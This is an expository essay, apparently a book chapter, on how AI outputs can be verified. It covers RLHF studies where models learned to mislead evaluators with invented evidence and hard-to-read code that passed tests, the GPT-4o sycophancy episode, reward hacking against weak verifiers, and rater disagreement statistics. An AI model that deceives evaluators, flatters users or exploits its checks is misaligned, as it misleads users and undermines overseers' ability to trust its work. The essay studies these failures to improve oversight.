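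Critics of these accounts object that people can be wrong about what is good for them. A smoker who doesn't know the risks is an easy case, because better information would change the smoker's preference. Rawls describes a harder one, a clever man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepts that counting grass is good for him. Philosophers who think friendship and knowledge benefit people even if they don't want them see this conclusion as a reason to reject such a theory. They also point to people who have learned to want little because they could never get more.

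A response-dependent theorist can reply that wants formed by deprivation don't count, but then has to explain what deprivation is without relying on a prior idea of a good life.

Overseers can often act without settling which theory is right, because people can have the right to make a decision even when they decide badly. A hospital respects a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if every doctor there thinks it a mistake. The theories differ in practice mainly on whether to try to change someone's mind. Someone who thinks the grass counter is missing out has a reason to argue with him, but a system trained only to satisfy his present wishes never would.

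### Approval up, correctness unchanged

When an answer can be checked against an independent standard, researchers can measure the evaluator's error directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward derived from people's ratings. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

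| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When the reward came from ratings of similar answers, evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, worse than chance. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed every test the evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

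When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem rather than the training algorithm. The models were small and dated from 2023, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But the Gemini solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic in 2026 misled its AI judge in a similar way.

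### What the GPT-4o signals measured

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

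Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgment.

The user trial relied on clicks, comparisons, and usage. A click shows whether a user liked or disliked a reply at that moment, and a comparison shows which of two replies someone preferred on reading them. Usage shows that people came back, perhaps because the model helped them or because they had formed a habit. None of these signals shows whether advice was sound or whether the user was still glad of it a month later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

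A single user also can't see how the model treats everyone else. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and a model praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A plan that gets praise then has an 80% chance of being good. If an update makes the model praise 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, the chance falls to 51%. More users get praise, but it is now almost no evidence that their plans are good. Testers who try many conversations can notice this, which may be why some of them had doubts that didn't show up in the users' ratings.

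### Where flattery comes from

Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how training on ratings can increase sycophancy. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 30% of the time before this training. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, and β is 1, agreement rises to 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7), or 54%. If agreeing earns one point less, it falls to 14%.

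To see how often real reward models favour agreement, researchers wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 30%. But the penalty requires a program that can recognise both the false belief and the agreement, so it works best where facts are easy to check.

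People's ratings are only part of the reason models agree too readily with users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human preferences, using a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user. In one, where paid workers rated replies as if they had asked the questions, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, with no further training.

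Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. Most of it was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Human ratings may still be partly responsible, because earlier training often uses example replies written by other models, and ratings may have shaped those models.

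Part of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that even models trained only to predict text gave weight to a wrong claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor. They rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected, but every version with further training did so more often. Better ratings might therefore make models less likely to give in to objections but leave much of their deference to claims in the prompt.

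### Splitting a mixed task

Suppose a café owner in Lyon who reads little English asks an AI system to translate the menu. *Café noisette* is an espresso with a little milk, but the system translates it as "hazelnut coffee". It also translates *praliné*, which contains ground nuts, as "caramel". The owner approves both because they sound appetising. That approval is weak evidence of accuracy, and the second mistake could harm a customer with a nut allergy. Someone who knows both languages should check the translations.

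The owner's approval settles whether the menu should sound formal or playful. But "homemade", which sounds like a choice of style, is also a claim about where the cakes come from.

A single overall score lets charm make up for mistakes. A translation that gets 6 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for charm averages 8, which is higher than the 7.5 average of one that gets 10 for accuracy and 5 for charm. Instead, the bilingual checker can reject inaccurate versions and let the owner choose among the rest. The check should come first because the owner can make an informed choice only if they know what the English says.

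Suppose a best man asks an AI system to draft a wedding speech. The speech is harder to divide, because several people have a say.

| Part of the speech | What makes it good | What the best man's approval does |
|---|---|---|
| The year the couple met | The facts | Indicates it, if he remembers |
| The story of the missed ferry | Whether it happened, and whether the couple want it told | Indicates both |
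| Sounding the way he wants to sound | His own preference | Settles it |
| Making the guests laugh | Their reaction on the day | Indicates it |

The best man could ask the couple whether they would like the ferry story, but that would spoil the surprise. If he asks the bride's sister instead, her answer is only a prediction of what they would think.

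## What can be checked when competent judges keep disagreeing?

A 78-year-old man has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks after a severe stroke. Years earlier, he signed a statement refusing "futile treatment". His doctors think he has a 4% chance of ever leaving hospital. His own decision would settle the matter, but he can't make one, so the hospital asks ten experienced doctors whether more time on the ventilator would be futile. Six say yes and four say no.

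### Why the doctors might disagree

When doctors disagree about whether keeping a patient on a ventilator is futile, one may have made a mistake, such as reading 4% as 40%, and another may not have seen the latest brain scan. The question may also be unclear. The ventilator is working if "futile" means that treatment can't keep the patient alive, but it is probably failing if the word means that treatment can't get him home. The hospital can fix all of these problems. But even doctors who agree on the facts, and who all take "futile" to mean "not worth the burden", may differ over whether a 4% chance is worth more weeks on a machine.

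*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences of interpretation from error. It writes person i's view of case j as

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

where μ_j is the value for the whole population and δ_ij is how far this person's view departs from it. Suppose doctors rate futility from 0 to 100, the population's value is 60 and one doctor's departure is +20. That doctor's considered view is 80, but after a long shift the doctor may write 70. The rating is 10 above the population's value, which combines a real difference of 20 with an error of −10, and nobody can separate the two from a single rating.

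### Rating the same cases again

The hospital can tell these kinds of disagreement apart by having doctors rate 100 past cases several times, changing one thing at a time. It first has them rate the cases twice with nothing changed. If each doctor makes random errors on 10% of yes-or-no ratings, a doctor's two ratings of the same case will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Two doctors with identical views will also disagree 18% of the time, so only disagreement above that level points to a real difference between them.

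The hospital then gives two doctors a shared definition of "futile", then the same records, and then a chance to discuss the cases. The doctors rate the cases again after each step. Suppose they disagree on 50 of the 100 cases at first, 40 after the definition, 33 after the records and 30 after the discussion. Slips still affect the last ratings. If there is an 18% chance that exactly one doctor slips on a given case, and the doctors truly differ on d cases, they will disagree on about 0.82d + 0.18(100 − d) cases. This equals 30 when d is about 19.

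Discussion needs the most care because a junior doctor may defer to a senior one. The doctors should therefore give their new ratings in private, say which fact or argument changed their minds, and rate the cases again a month later. Even a disagreement that remains after these steps may end when someone thinks of a new argument.

### Sentences that people read differently

Researchers who study language have found lasting disagreement in much simpler tasks. In *textual inference*, people judge whether one sentence, such as "A man is giving a concert", follows from another, such as "A man is playing a guitar on a stage". In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had people rate such pairs from five datasets on a scale. The datasets had reported high agreement, but on some pairs people kept disagreeing as more ratings came in. If 60% of people think a sentence follows, going from ten raters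 to 1,000 cuts the standard error of the estimated share from about 15 percentage points to about 1.5, but the estimate still settles near 60%.

Judges may keep disagreeing even when only one side is right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes the disagreements that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found to differences in how individuals interpreted a situation. Raters in the 2020 study also disagreed when they judged sentences that imply an unstated action, as "she began the book" implies reading. But according to the paper, usually only one label was correct, and people went wrong because they had trouble imagining a different scenario.

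### Training on the whole spread of answers

Developers can train a model on a *soft label*, such as "60% yes, 40% no", instead of the majority's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with two tasks, predicting the distribution of people's labels for each item and predicting which label a particular person chose.

The scoring depends on the type of label, as *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains. For yes-or-no labels, the competition adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, so predicting 80/20 when people split 60/40 gives an error of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For ratings on a scale, it measures how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. If half of the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, a prediction that everyone chooses 3 gets the average right but has an error of 2.

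Predicting each person's label can also produce the distribution of labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave language models examples of labels and had them predict what particular people would choose. Combining these predictions gave competitive soft labels, which are distributions over the possible labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models on each person's labels and explanations, which took hundreds of examples per person. A single model shared by everyone needed fewer resources but was much worse at telling people apart.

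Random mistakes would be hard to predict, so these results suggest that much of the disagreement is systematic. But systematic disagreement can still come from error, as when a doctor always misreads the same kind of chart, so developers should look for errors before they treat the distribution of judgments as the target.

Asking a model for its probabilities doesn't replace asking people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites work in which distributions from language models matched human disagreement only partly and varied from model to model. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares panels of model judges with the recorded distribution of human labels rather than with a single label assumed to be true. As with AI reviewers, a larger panel adds less when its judges' errors overlap. If the errors of 32 judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as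 precise as that of two independent judges.

A model that perfectly predicts a split of six doctors to four still leaves open whether the six are right.

### Hume's qualified critics

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume sets the standard by the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, so people can argue about it with evidence. Someone grading answers this way would test the judges first. The hospital could plant errors in old charts and count only the votes of doctors who notice them.

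Hume accepts that some differences among good critics are "entirely blameless on both sides". A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which preference is right. If the doctors differ only in temperament, a grader should accept both answers. But Hume thinks that approving of cruelty spoils a poem, so he wouldn't treat every moral difference as blameless.

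The main objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes, is that choosing the critics requires the kind of judgment they are supposed to supply. If we identify good critics by the works they admire, the argument is circular. If we identify them by Hume's five marks, we need other judges to decide whether a critic has made the right comparisons. Similarly, planted errors can show whether a doctor is careful, but not whether the doctor's low opinion of life with a severe disability comes from experience or prejudice.

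### Gallie's contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, begins with ordinary disputes, in which both sides use a word in the same way. Two people who disagree over whether a picture is in oils or tempera, for example, know what would settle the question. Gallie thinks that with concepts such as art and democracy, people also disagree about the proper use of the word. According to Pennanen's (2021) dissertation of the same title, Gallie claims that these disputes are genuine even though they are endless and reason can't resolve them.

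"Futile" may work like this if one doctor is thinking of survival, another of comfort and another of the patient's plans. A grader who follows Gallie wouldn't mark an answer down for choosing one of these senses. But the answer should state which sense it uses, use it consistently and respond to the best case for the others.

If no argument can settle the dispute, it is unclear why we should think the doctors share one concept rather than use one word for three. *After essentially contested concepts* discusses whether Gallie's theory leads to a radical relativism he never intended. Gallie's answer is that rival uses descend from an original example that all sides accept, but it is hard to say what that example would be for "futile". Another critic, the philosopher Väyrynen, argues that many words that express no value share the features Gallie describes, such as having several dimensions.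 A city can be big in area or in population. Graders therefore can't identify contested questions just by looking for words like "good" and "fair".

### Hart, Dworkin and hard cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the general words in a rule clearly cover some cases, clearly exclude others and leave borderline cases that the rule doesn't decide. For example, the word "futile" clearly covers ventilating a man who died an hour ago but not one who will wake tomorrow, while a patient with a 4% chance of waking is near the border. Hart thought judges make a limited amount of new law in borderline cases. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) quotes his view that there isn't "one uniquely correct answer to be found", only a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. A grader applying this view would mark answers to clear cases right or wrong and, in borderline cases, accept any answer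 that weighs the relevant interests.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, compares two orders to a sergeant. If the order is to take the five most experienced men on patrol, someone can check the choice against service records, but if it is to pick any five, a checker can only count them. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, replies that judges, as Hart describes them, aren't like the sergeant who may pick anyone, because they have to respect earlier decisions by courts at their own level.

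The legal philosopher Shapiro recounts a harder case for Hart from Dworkin's later work. The US Supreme Court stopped an almost finished $100 million dam to protect a three-inch fish. Chief Justice Burger thought this wasted public money but believed the text of the law required it. Justice Powell thought courts should avoid absurd readings unless the legislature clearly wanted them. If Burger had been free to make law, it is hard to see why he chose a result he thought wasteful. The two judges also disagreed about what makes something the law, which is a problem for Hart if the law rests on what judges agree to count as law. Similarly, graders may disagree about how to read a mark scheme, not just about how to fill its gaps.

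Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, argues that an answer can be right even if nobody can prove it. He says judges should look for the answer that best fits settled law and, if two fit equally well, choose the morally better one. He compares this to a game in which players say whatever about David Copperfield best explains what Dickens wrote. Reasonable players may disagree about whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, but one answer may still be better. There is no right answer to whether he had type A blood, because nothing in the novel bears on it. Dworkin believes that legal questions without a right answer must be extremely rare in the United States and Britain, where there is so much settled law.

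A grader who agrees with Dworkin would keep looking for evidence instead of accepting both answers. If the man chose a risky heart operation at 70, that choice may support reading "futile" narrowly, though he may have regretted it.

The strongest objection is that moral theories may have no common scale, in which case neither of two conceptions of respect for the patient is better. Dworkin doubts this but admits he hasn't ruled it out. One signed statement and a few medical records are also much thinner evidence than a novel, so questions like the one about blood type are probably more common here than in law. Even if a right answer exists, a grader who can't recognise it can't use it for marking.

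### Disagreement without fault

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel argues that two people can disagree over whether Picasso was a better artist than Matisse without either being at fault, because a claim can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. He is responding to the argument that one of them must believe something false, since Picasso either was better or wasn't. A grader who accepts Kölbel's view could pass both answers and check only whether each is consistent with its author's own standards.

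But if each person is right from their own perspective, it is unclear what they disagree about. Dugas raises this objection against Kölbel using claims about what is tasty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a similar objection to the view that moral claims report the speaker's attitudes. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says it isn't, and each is only reporting an attitude, both can be right and they aren't disagreeing. The doctors don't think they are reporting tastes, and the hospital can follow only one of their recommendations.

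### What can still be checked

A hospital can check much of the advice without choosing between these theories. For example, if an AI system recommends keeping the man on the ventilator, the hospital can check the system's reasons.

| Claim in the advice | What the hospital finds |
|---|---|
| He has a 15% chance of leaving hospital. | Of 100 similar patients, 4 left. |
| The only choices are to stop today or continue indefinitely. | Doctors could continue for one more week and then review the decision. |
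| He left no instructions. | The same advice later quotes his signed statement. |
| Only his wishes should count. | The advice also gives weight to what the staff would prefer. |

The first check depends on records of only 100 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The records are good evidence against a rate of 15%, but they can't distinguish 4% from 6%. Finding the missing option takes a clinician who knows the alternatives. A reader can see the contradiction and the misapplied standard in the text itself.

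Even after the system fixes all four faults, it could recommend either course. It might recommend stopping treatment because a 4% chance doesn't justify more weeks on the machine, or continuing because a man who chose a risky operation would have taken this chance too. The hospital can check whether he had the operation, but not how much that choice should count. Both recommendations deserve to pass, but a model rewarded only for passing these checks may learn to make no recommendation. Developers should therefore also require it to make one and explain what would change it.

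### Reporting the verdict

The hospital could report the doctors' answers in several honest ways, each of which leaves something out.

| Form | Report on this man | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Futile | The four doctors who disagreed |
| Distribution | 60% futile, 40% not | Their reasons, and how sure each was |
| Named standard | Futile, meaning a less than 5% chance of leaving hospital | The dispute over the 5% line |
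| Verdict with dissent | Futile, by six to four; the four think he would have taken the chance | Views that none of the ten held |

A model trained on majority labels receives the same signal from a six-to-four vote as from a unanimous one. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such models may just reproduce the majority's perspective, and tests models separately on items where people agree and items where they don't.

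Reporting the distribution of votes preserves the minority view, but it can still mislead. Ten doctors who are each 60% sure would all vote yes, which would look like certainty. If six doctors vote yes and four vote no, but two of the four misread the chart, removing those two votes raises the yes share from 60% to 75%, so the re-rating should come first. Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of how doctors in general would vote, since a six-to-four split is compatible with about 31% to 83% of them saying yes.

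A verdict is easiest to check when its standard is stated, and people who reject the standard can see exactly what they are rejecting. But the 5% cutoff makes the verdict look more precise than the evidence, which allows for anything from 2% to 10%. With a 1% cutoff, the same patient's treatment wouldn't count as futile.

A dissent gives readers the reasons on both sides, though they have more to read. It also lets the hospital see which argument is affected if the man's sister later finds a letter about his operation.

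Whichever form it uses, the hospital must either leave the ventilator on or turn it off, so it needs a rule for turning votes into a decision. A simple majority rule would stop the treatment, while a rule that requires eight votes out of ten to stop would continue it.

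## How can the verifiability of a task be measured?

An overseer can measure four things separately: how far independent evaluators agree, how much effort checking an answer takes compared with producing it, how long it takes for later events to settle the question, and how often the verifier is wrong. When ten doctors at a hospital split six to four about a patient, their vote measures only the first of these. The verifier's error rate needs to be measured both before and after a developer trains a system against the verifier, because that training can change it.

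### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two teachers each mark the same 100 essays as pass or fail. They both pass 40, both fail 30, and disagree on the rest, with each teacher passing 15 that the other fails. They agree on 70% of the essays, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each teacher passes 55 essays in total. Two people who each passed 55% of essays at random would, on average, both pass 30.25% and both fail 20.25%, so they would agree on 50.5%.

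*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the teachers, kappa is (0.70 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) = 0.39. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the pool. For the essays, D_o is 0.30. The pool contains 110 passes and 90 fails, so two ratings drawn at random differ 49.7% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.497 = 0.40. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with rating scales. On a five-point scale, for example, researchers can use the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 have a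 disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 have a disagreement of 16.

Both statistics depend on the mix of items. If the teachers had both passed 85 essays, both failed 5 and disagreed on 10, with each teacher passing five of those, they would have agreed on 90%. They would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa would be only 0.44.

### Two committees judge the same papers

In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, copied 10% of the submitted papers and sent the two copies to separate committees, which did not know about the duplication. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%, so kappa, a measure of agreement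 beyond chance, is about 0.34. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. These count as agreements, although no committee made a final decision on them. Without them, the committees' disagreement rate is 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

The committees also chose a few papers for talks or other special attention. One chose 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed on more than 94% of papers, because both left nearly all of them out. Kappa for this choice is about 0.08.

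The organisers then asked the committee chairs about the disagreements and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers the chair called the paper borderline, in 45% the chair stood by their own committee, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The 23% therefore includes close calls, different values and mistakes.

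Running every decision twice doubles the reviewing work, so researchers also estimate disagreement from ordinary reviews. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared pairs of papers using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers' scores agreed on which paper was better 61.0% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Different people reviewed different papers, which adds noise to that figure. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated a second committee for ICLR, another machine learning conference. With three reviewers per committee, the simulated disagreement rate for 2021 matched the rate at NeurIPS.

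### Agreement without truth, and truth without agreement

Evaluators may agree because they all see the truth or because they all make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges, made by giving five open models two styles of instruction each. The judges chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. A group of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth

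n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Here that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, even when all ten agree.

Greater accuracy didn't make the judges' errors more independent. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Greater independence didn't guarantee a more accurate majority vote either. A mixed group of 11 strong and weak models was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

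*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, though, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge also tend to be wrong in the same places. An overseer therefore can't assume that judges from different companies are independent. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models disagreed with each other less than human committees do, and least when the models came from the same family. Shared habits could produce that pattern without any gain in accuracy.

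Low agreement doesn't show that there is no right answer either. Suppose each examiner answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two examiners agree 58% of the time, and if half of the true answers are "yes", kappa is only 0.16. But the majority vote of 21 such examiners is right 97% of the time.

Test suites can disagree just as badly about questions of fact, such as whether a patch gives the wrong output on a particular input. Even if the SWE-ABS tests rejected every accepted patch that UTBoost's tests rejected, the two suites would have agreed on only 81% of the patches, with a kappa below 0.08.

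### Relative cost and time to resolution

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) measures checking cost with a ratio that it calls the *Verification Tax*:

V = (C_tests + C_review + C_security + C_rework) / C_generation.

Suppose an AI system writes a change to a program for $2, and the tests cost $1, the human review $40, the security check $5 and the repairs $12. The ratio of these later costs to the cost of writing the change is 58/2 = 29. If the model's price halves, the ratio rises to 58, even though checking is no harder. A low ratio may mean that reviewers are skipping their work, so the ratio is useful only alongside the checks' error rate.

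The ratio of checking time to writing time also depends on how many people check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author does the work of writing a paper once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to do the work of checking. If a paper takes 400 hours to write and 5 hours to check, the ratio is 0.0125 for one reader and 1.25 for a hundred.

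An average isn't enough to describe time to resolution, because some answers may never resolve. Suppose an investor backs 100 companies. After ten years, 30 have failed within the first three years, 50 were sold later, and 20 are still undecided. The investor can't calculate the average time to resolution but can report that 30% of cases resolved within three years and 80% within ten. Leaving out the undecided cases would be misleading, since an investor who looked only at resolved cases after three years would see only failures. Someone also has to set the longest acceptable delay, as the checking budget does in the model by Catalini and colleagues.

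### Error rates before and after training

To measure a verifier's error rate before and after training, researchers need a more trusted evaluator for comparison. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models as that evaluator. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 76–82% of verdicts, and a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

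During training, the researchers tracked the *exploitation rate*, which is how often, weighted by importance, the panel rejected a criterion that the verifier had newly begun to mark as met. With the weaker verifier, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger verifier reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment that weakened an exact verifier in seven ways. By the end of training, one weakened version gave a score of 0.940, while the exact score on 96 held-out cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. An audit of the verifier before training, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would follow.

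Such predictions are possible because some errors are much easier to exploit than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python". Training against it cut the model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. A flaw that rewarded opening with "Certainly" left the rate at 64.3%, and the model didn't exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. Leaky unit tests raised the training reward but didn't affect accuracy on held-out tasks.

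Training also invalidates any margin of error that developers calculated from a held-out set. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that such a margin holds only if later attempts come from the same pool as that set.

### Suspected errors in medical notes

Researchers can also compare kinds of claim by how often a strict checker confirms them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. A language model flagged 5,898 suspected errors in the notes as important enough to review. Two models from different companies then checked each suspected error against the note and the transcript, and were told to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model broke ties. This process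 confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error.

| Kind of suspected error | Suspected | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

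A checker can verify a dose in a note by comparing two numbers. To confirm an omission, the checker also has to decide what the note should have contained. This difference is evidence that claims about doses survive a hostile review more often than claims about omissions.

The checkers confirmed 6.1% of the suspected omissions, but this doesn't show how many were real. If the checkers never confirmed a false one, 6.1% is the share that were real multiplied by the share of real ones they confirmed. Perhaps 10% were real and the checkers confirmed most of them, or 60% were real and they confirmed one in ten. Between them, two clinicians reviewed 13 important suspected errors that the checkers had rejected, and judged all of them genuine. But the clinicians accepted almost everything they were shown, so they may have been lenient.

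The gradient also partly reflects importance. Among suspected errors that the checkers rated highly important, they confirmed 15.3% of omissions and 15.7% of all errors. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the checkers rejected 10 because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks for an allergy only under "allergies" might still count its absence there as an omission.

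Changing the instructions had the largest effect. Fox and colleagues had one of the models review 1,295 of the suspected errors again, with instructions to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It confirmed 79.0% instead of 9.3%. Confirmation rates for the different kinds of error ranged from 63.0% to 94.3%, compared with 2.8% to 30.8% for the original panel. The rate for text under the wrong heading rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. The order of the other kinds changed less, but the size of the gradient clearly depends on the checker's standard as well as the type of claim.

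The two original checkers agreed on 86.2% of the suspected errors, but kappa was only 0.44, because both rejected most of what they saw.

### An index built from eight scores

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) try to measure how feasible it is to train an AI system on each kind of work. Their RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do. A language model first decides whether each task needs a physical body. Tasks that need one fail this *physical gate* and score zero, as 43.9% of the scored tasks did. The model then rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

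| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulation | Developers can copy the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | The relevant information is available digitally | 5.8 |
| Variability | Cases are alike and need narrow knowledge | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
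| Tool access | Software can operate the tools directly | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | The work leaves something to inspect | 6.6 |

If S̄ is the average of a task's eight scores, its index is

(S̄ − 1)/9 × 100.

An average of 7.75, for example, gives 75. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the tasks' importance. Data entry keyers have the highest score, 76.1, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons.

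The researchers repeated the scoring with two other language models. The correlations between the three models' scores were 0.965 to 0.971 for occupations and 0.868 to 0.898 for tasks. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which of the three does the rating. It could still be wrong, because all three are language models that followed the same rubric and could share a mistaken idea of what makes work trainable.

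The zeros probably raise the correlations too, since the models easily agree that tasks like dishwashing are physical. The index's correlation with an older measure of exposure to AI was 0.912 across all tasks but only 0.379 among tasks that passed the gate. Correlation also doesn't capture differences in average score. Among tasks that passed the gate, one model's average was 59.6 and the main model's was 52.0.

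The score has not been validated against any outcome. A direct test would be to build a training environment for each of a set of high- and low-scoring tasks and compare how much models improve on them. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that their AI raters may be biased, and they leave comparing the scores with actual automation to later work. Under the rubric, raters also allow for methods that could plausibly arrive within five years, so each score is partly a forecast.

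Averaging the eight scores can also hide a very low one. A task that scores 1 on verification and 10 on everything else has an index of 87.5, well above the average for data entry keyers, although nobody can reliably check its results. The researchers defend equal weights by arguing that a task which is easy to verify but impossible to simulate is no better for training than one which is easy to simulate but impossible to verify. But that is a reason to let one very low score make the whole index low, which an average doesn't do. Such cases should be rare, because the eight scores mostly rise and fall together.

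Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) show in *Who Counts as Exposed?* how much such choices can matter. Their index identifies tasks that AI could speed up by at least half. Whether it counts more or fewer exposed workers than the standard benchmark depends on how much weight they give to tasks that would need software nobody has built yet, and data cannot determine the right weight.

### A rubric with human raters

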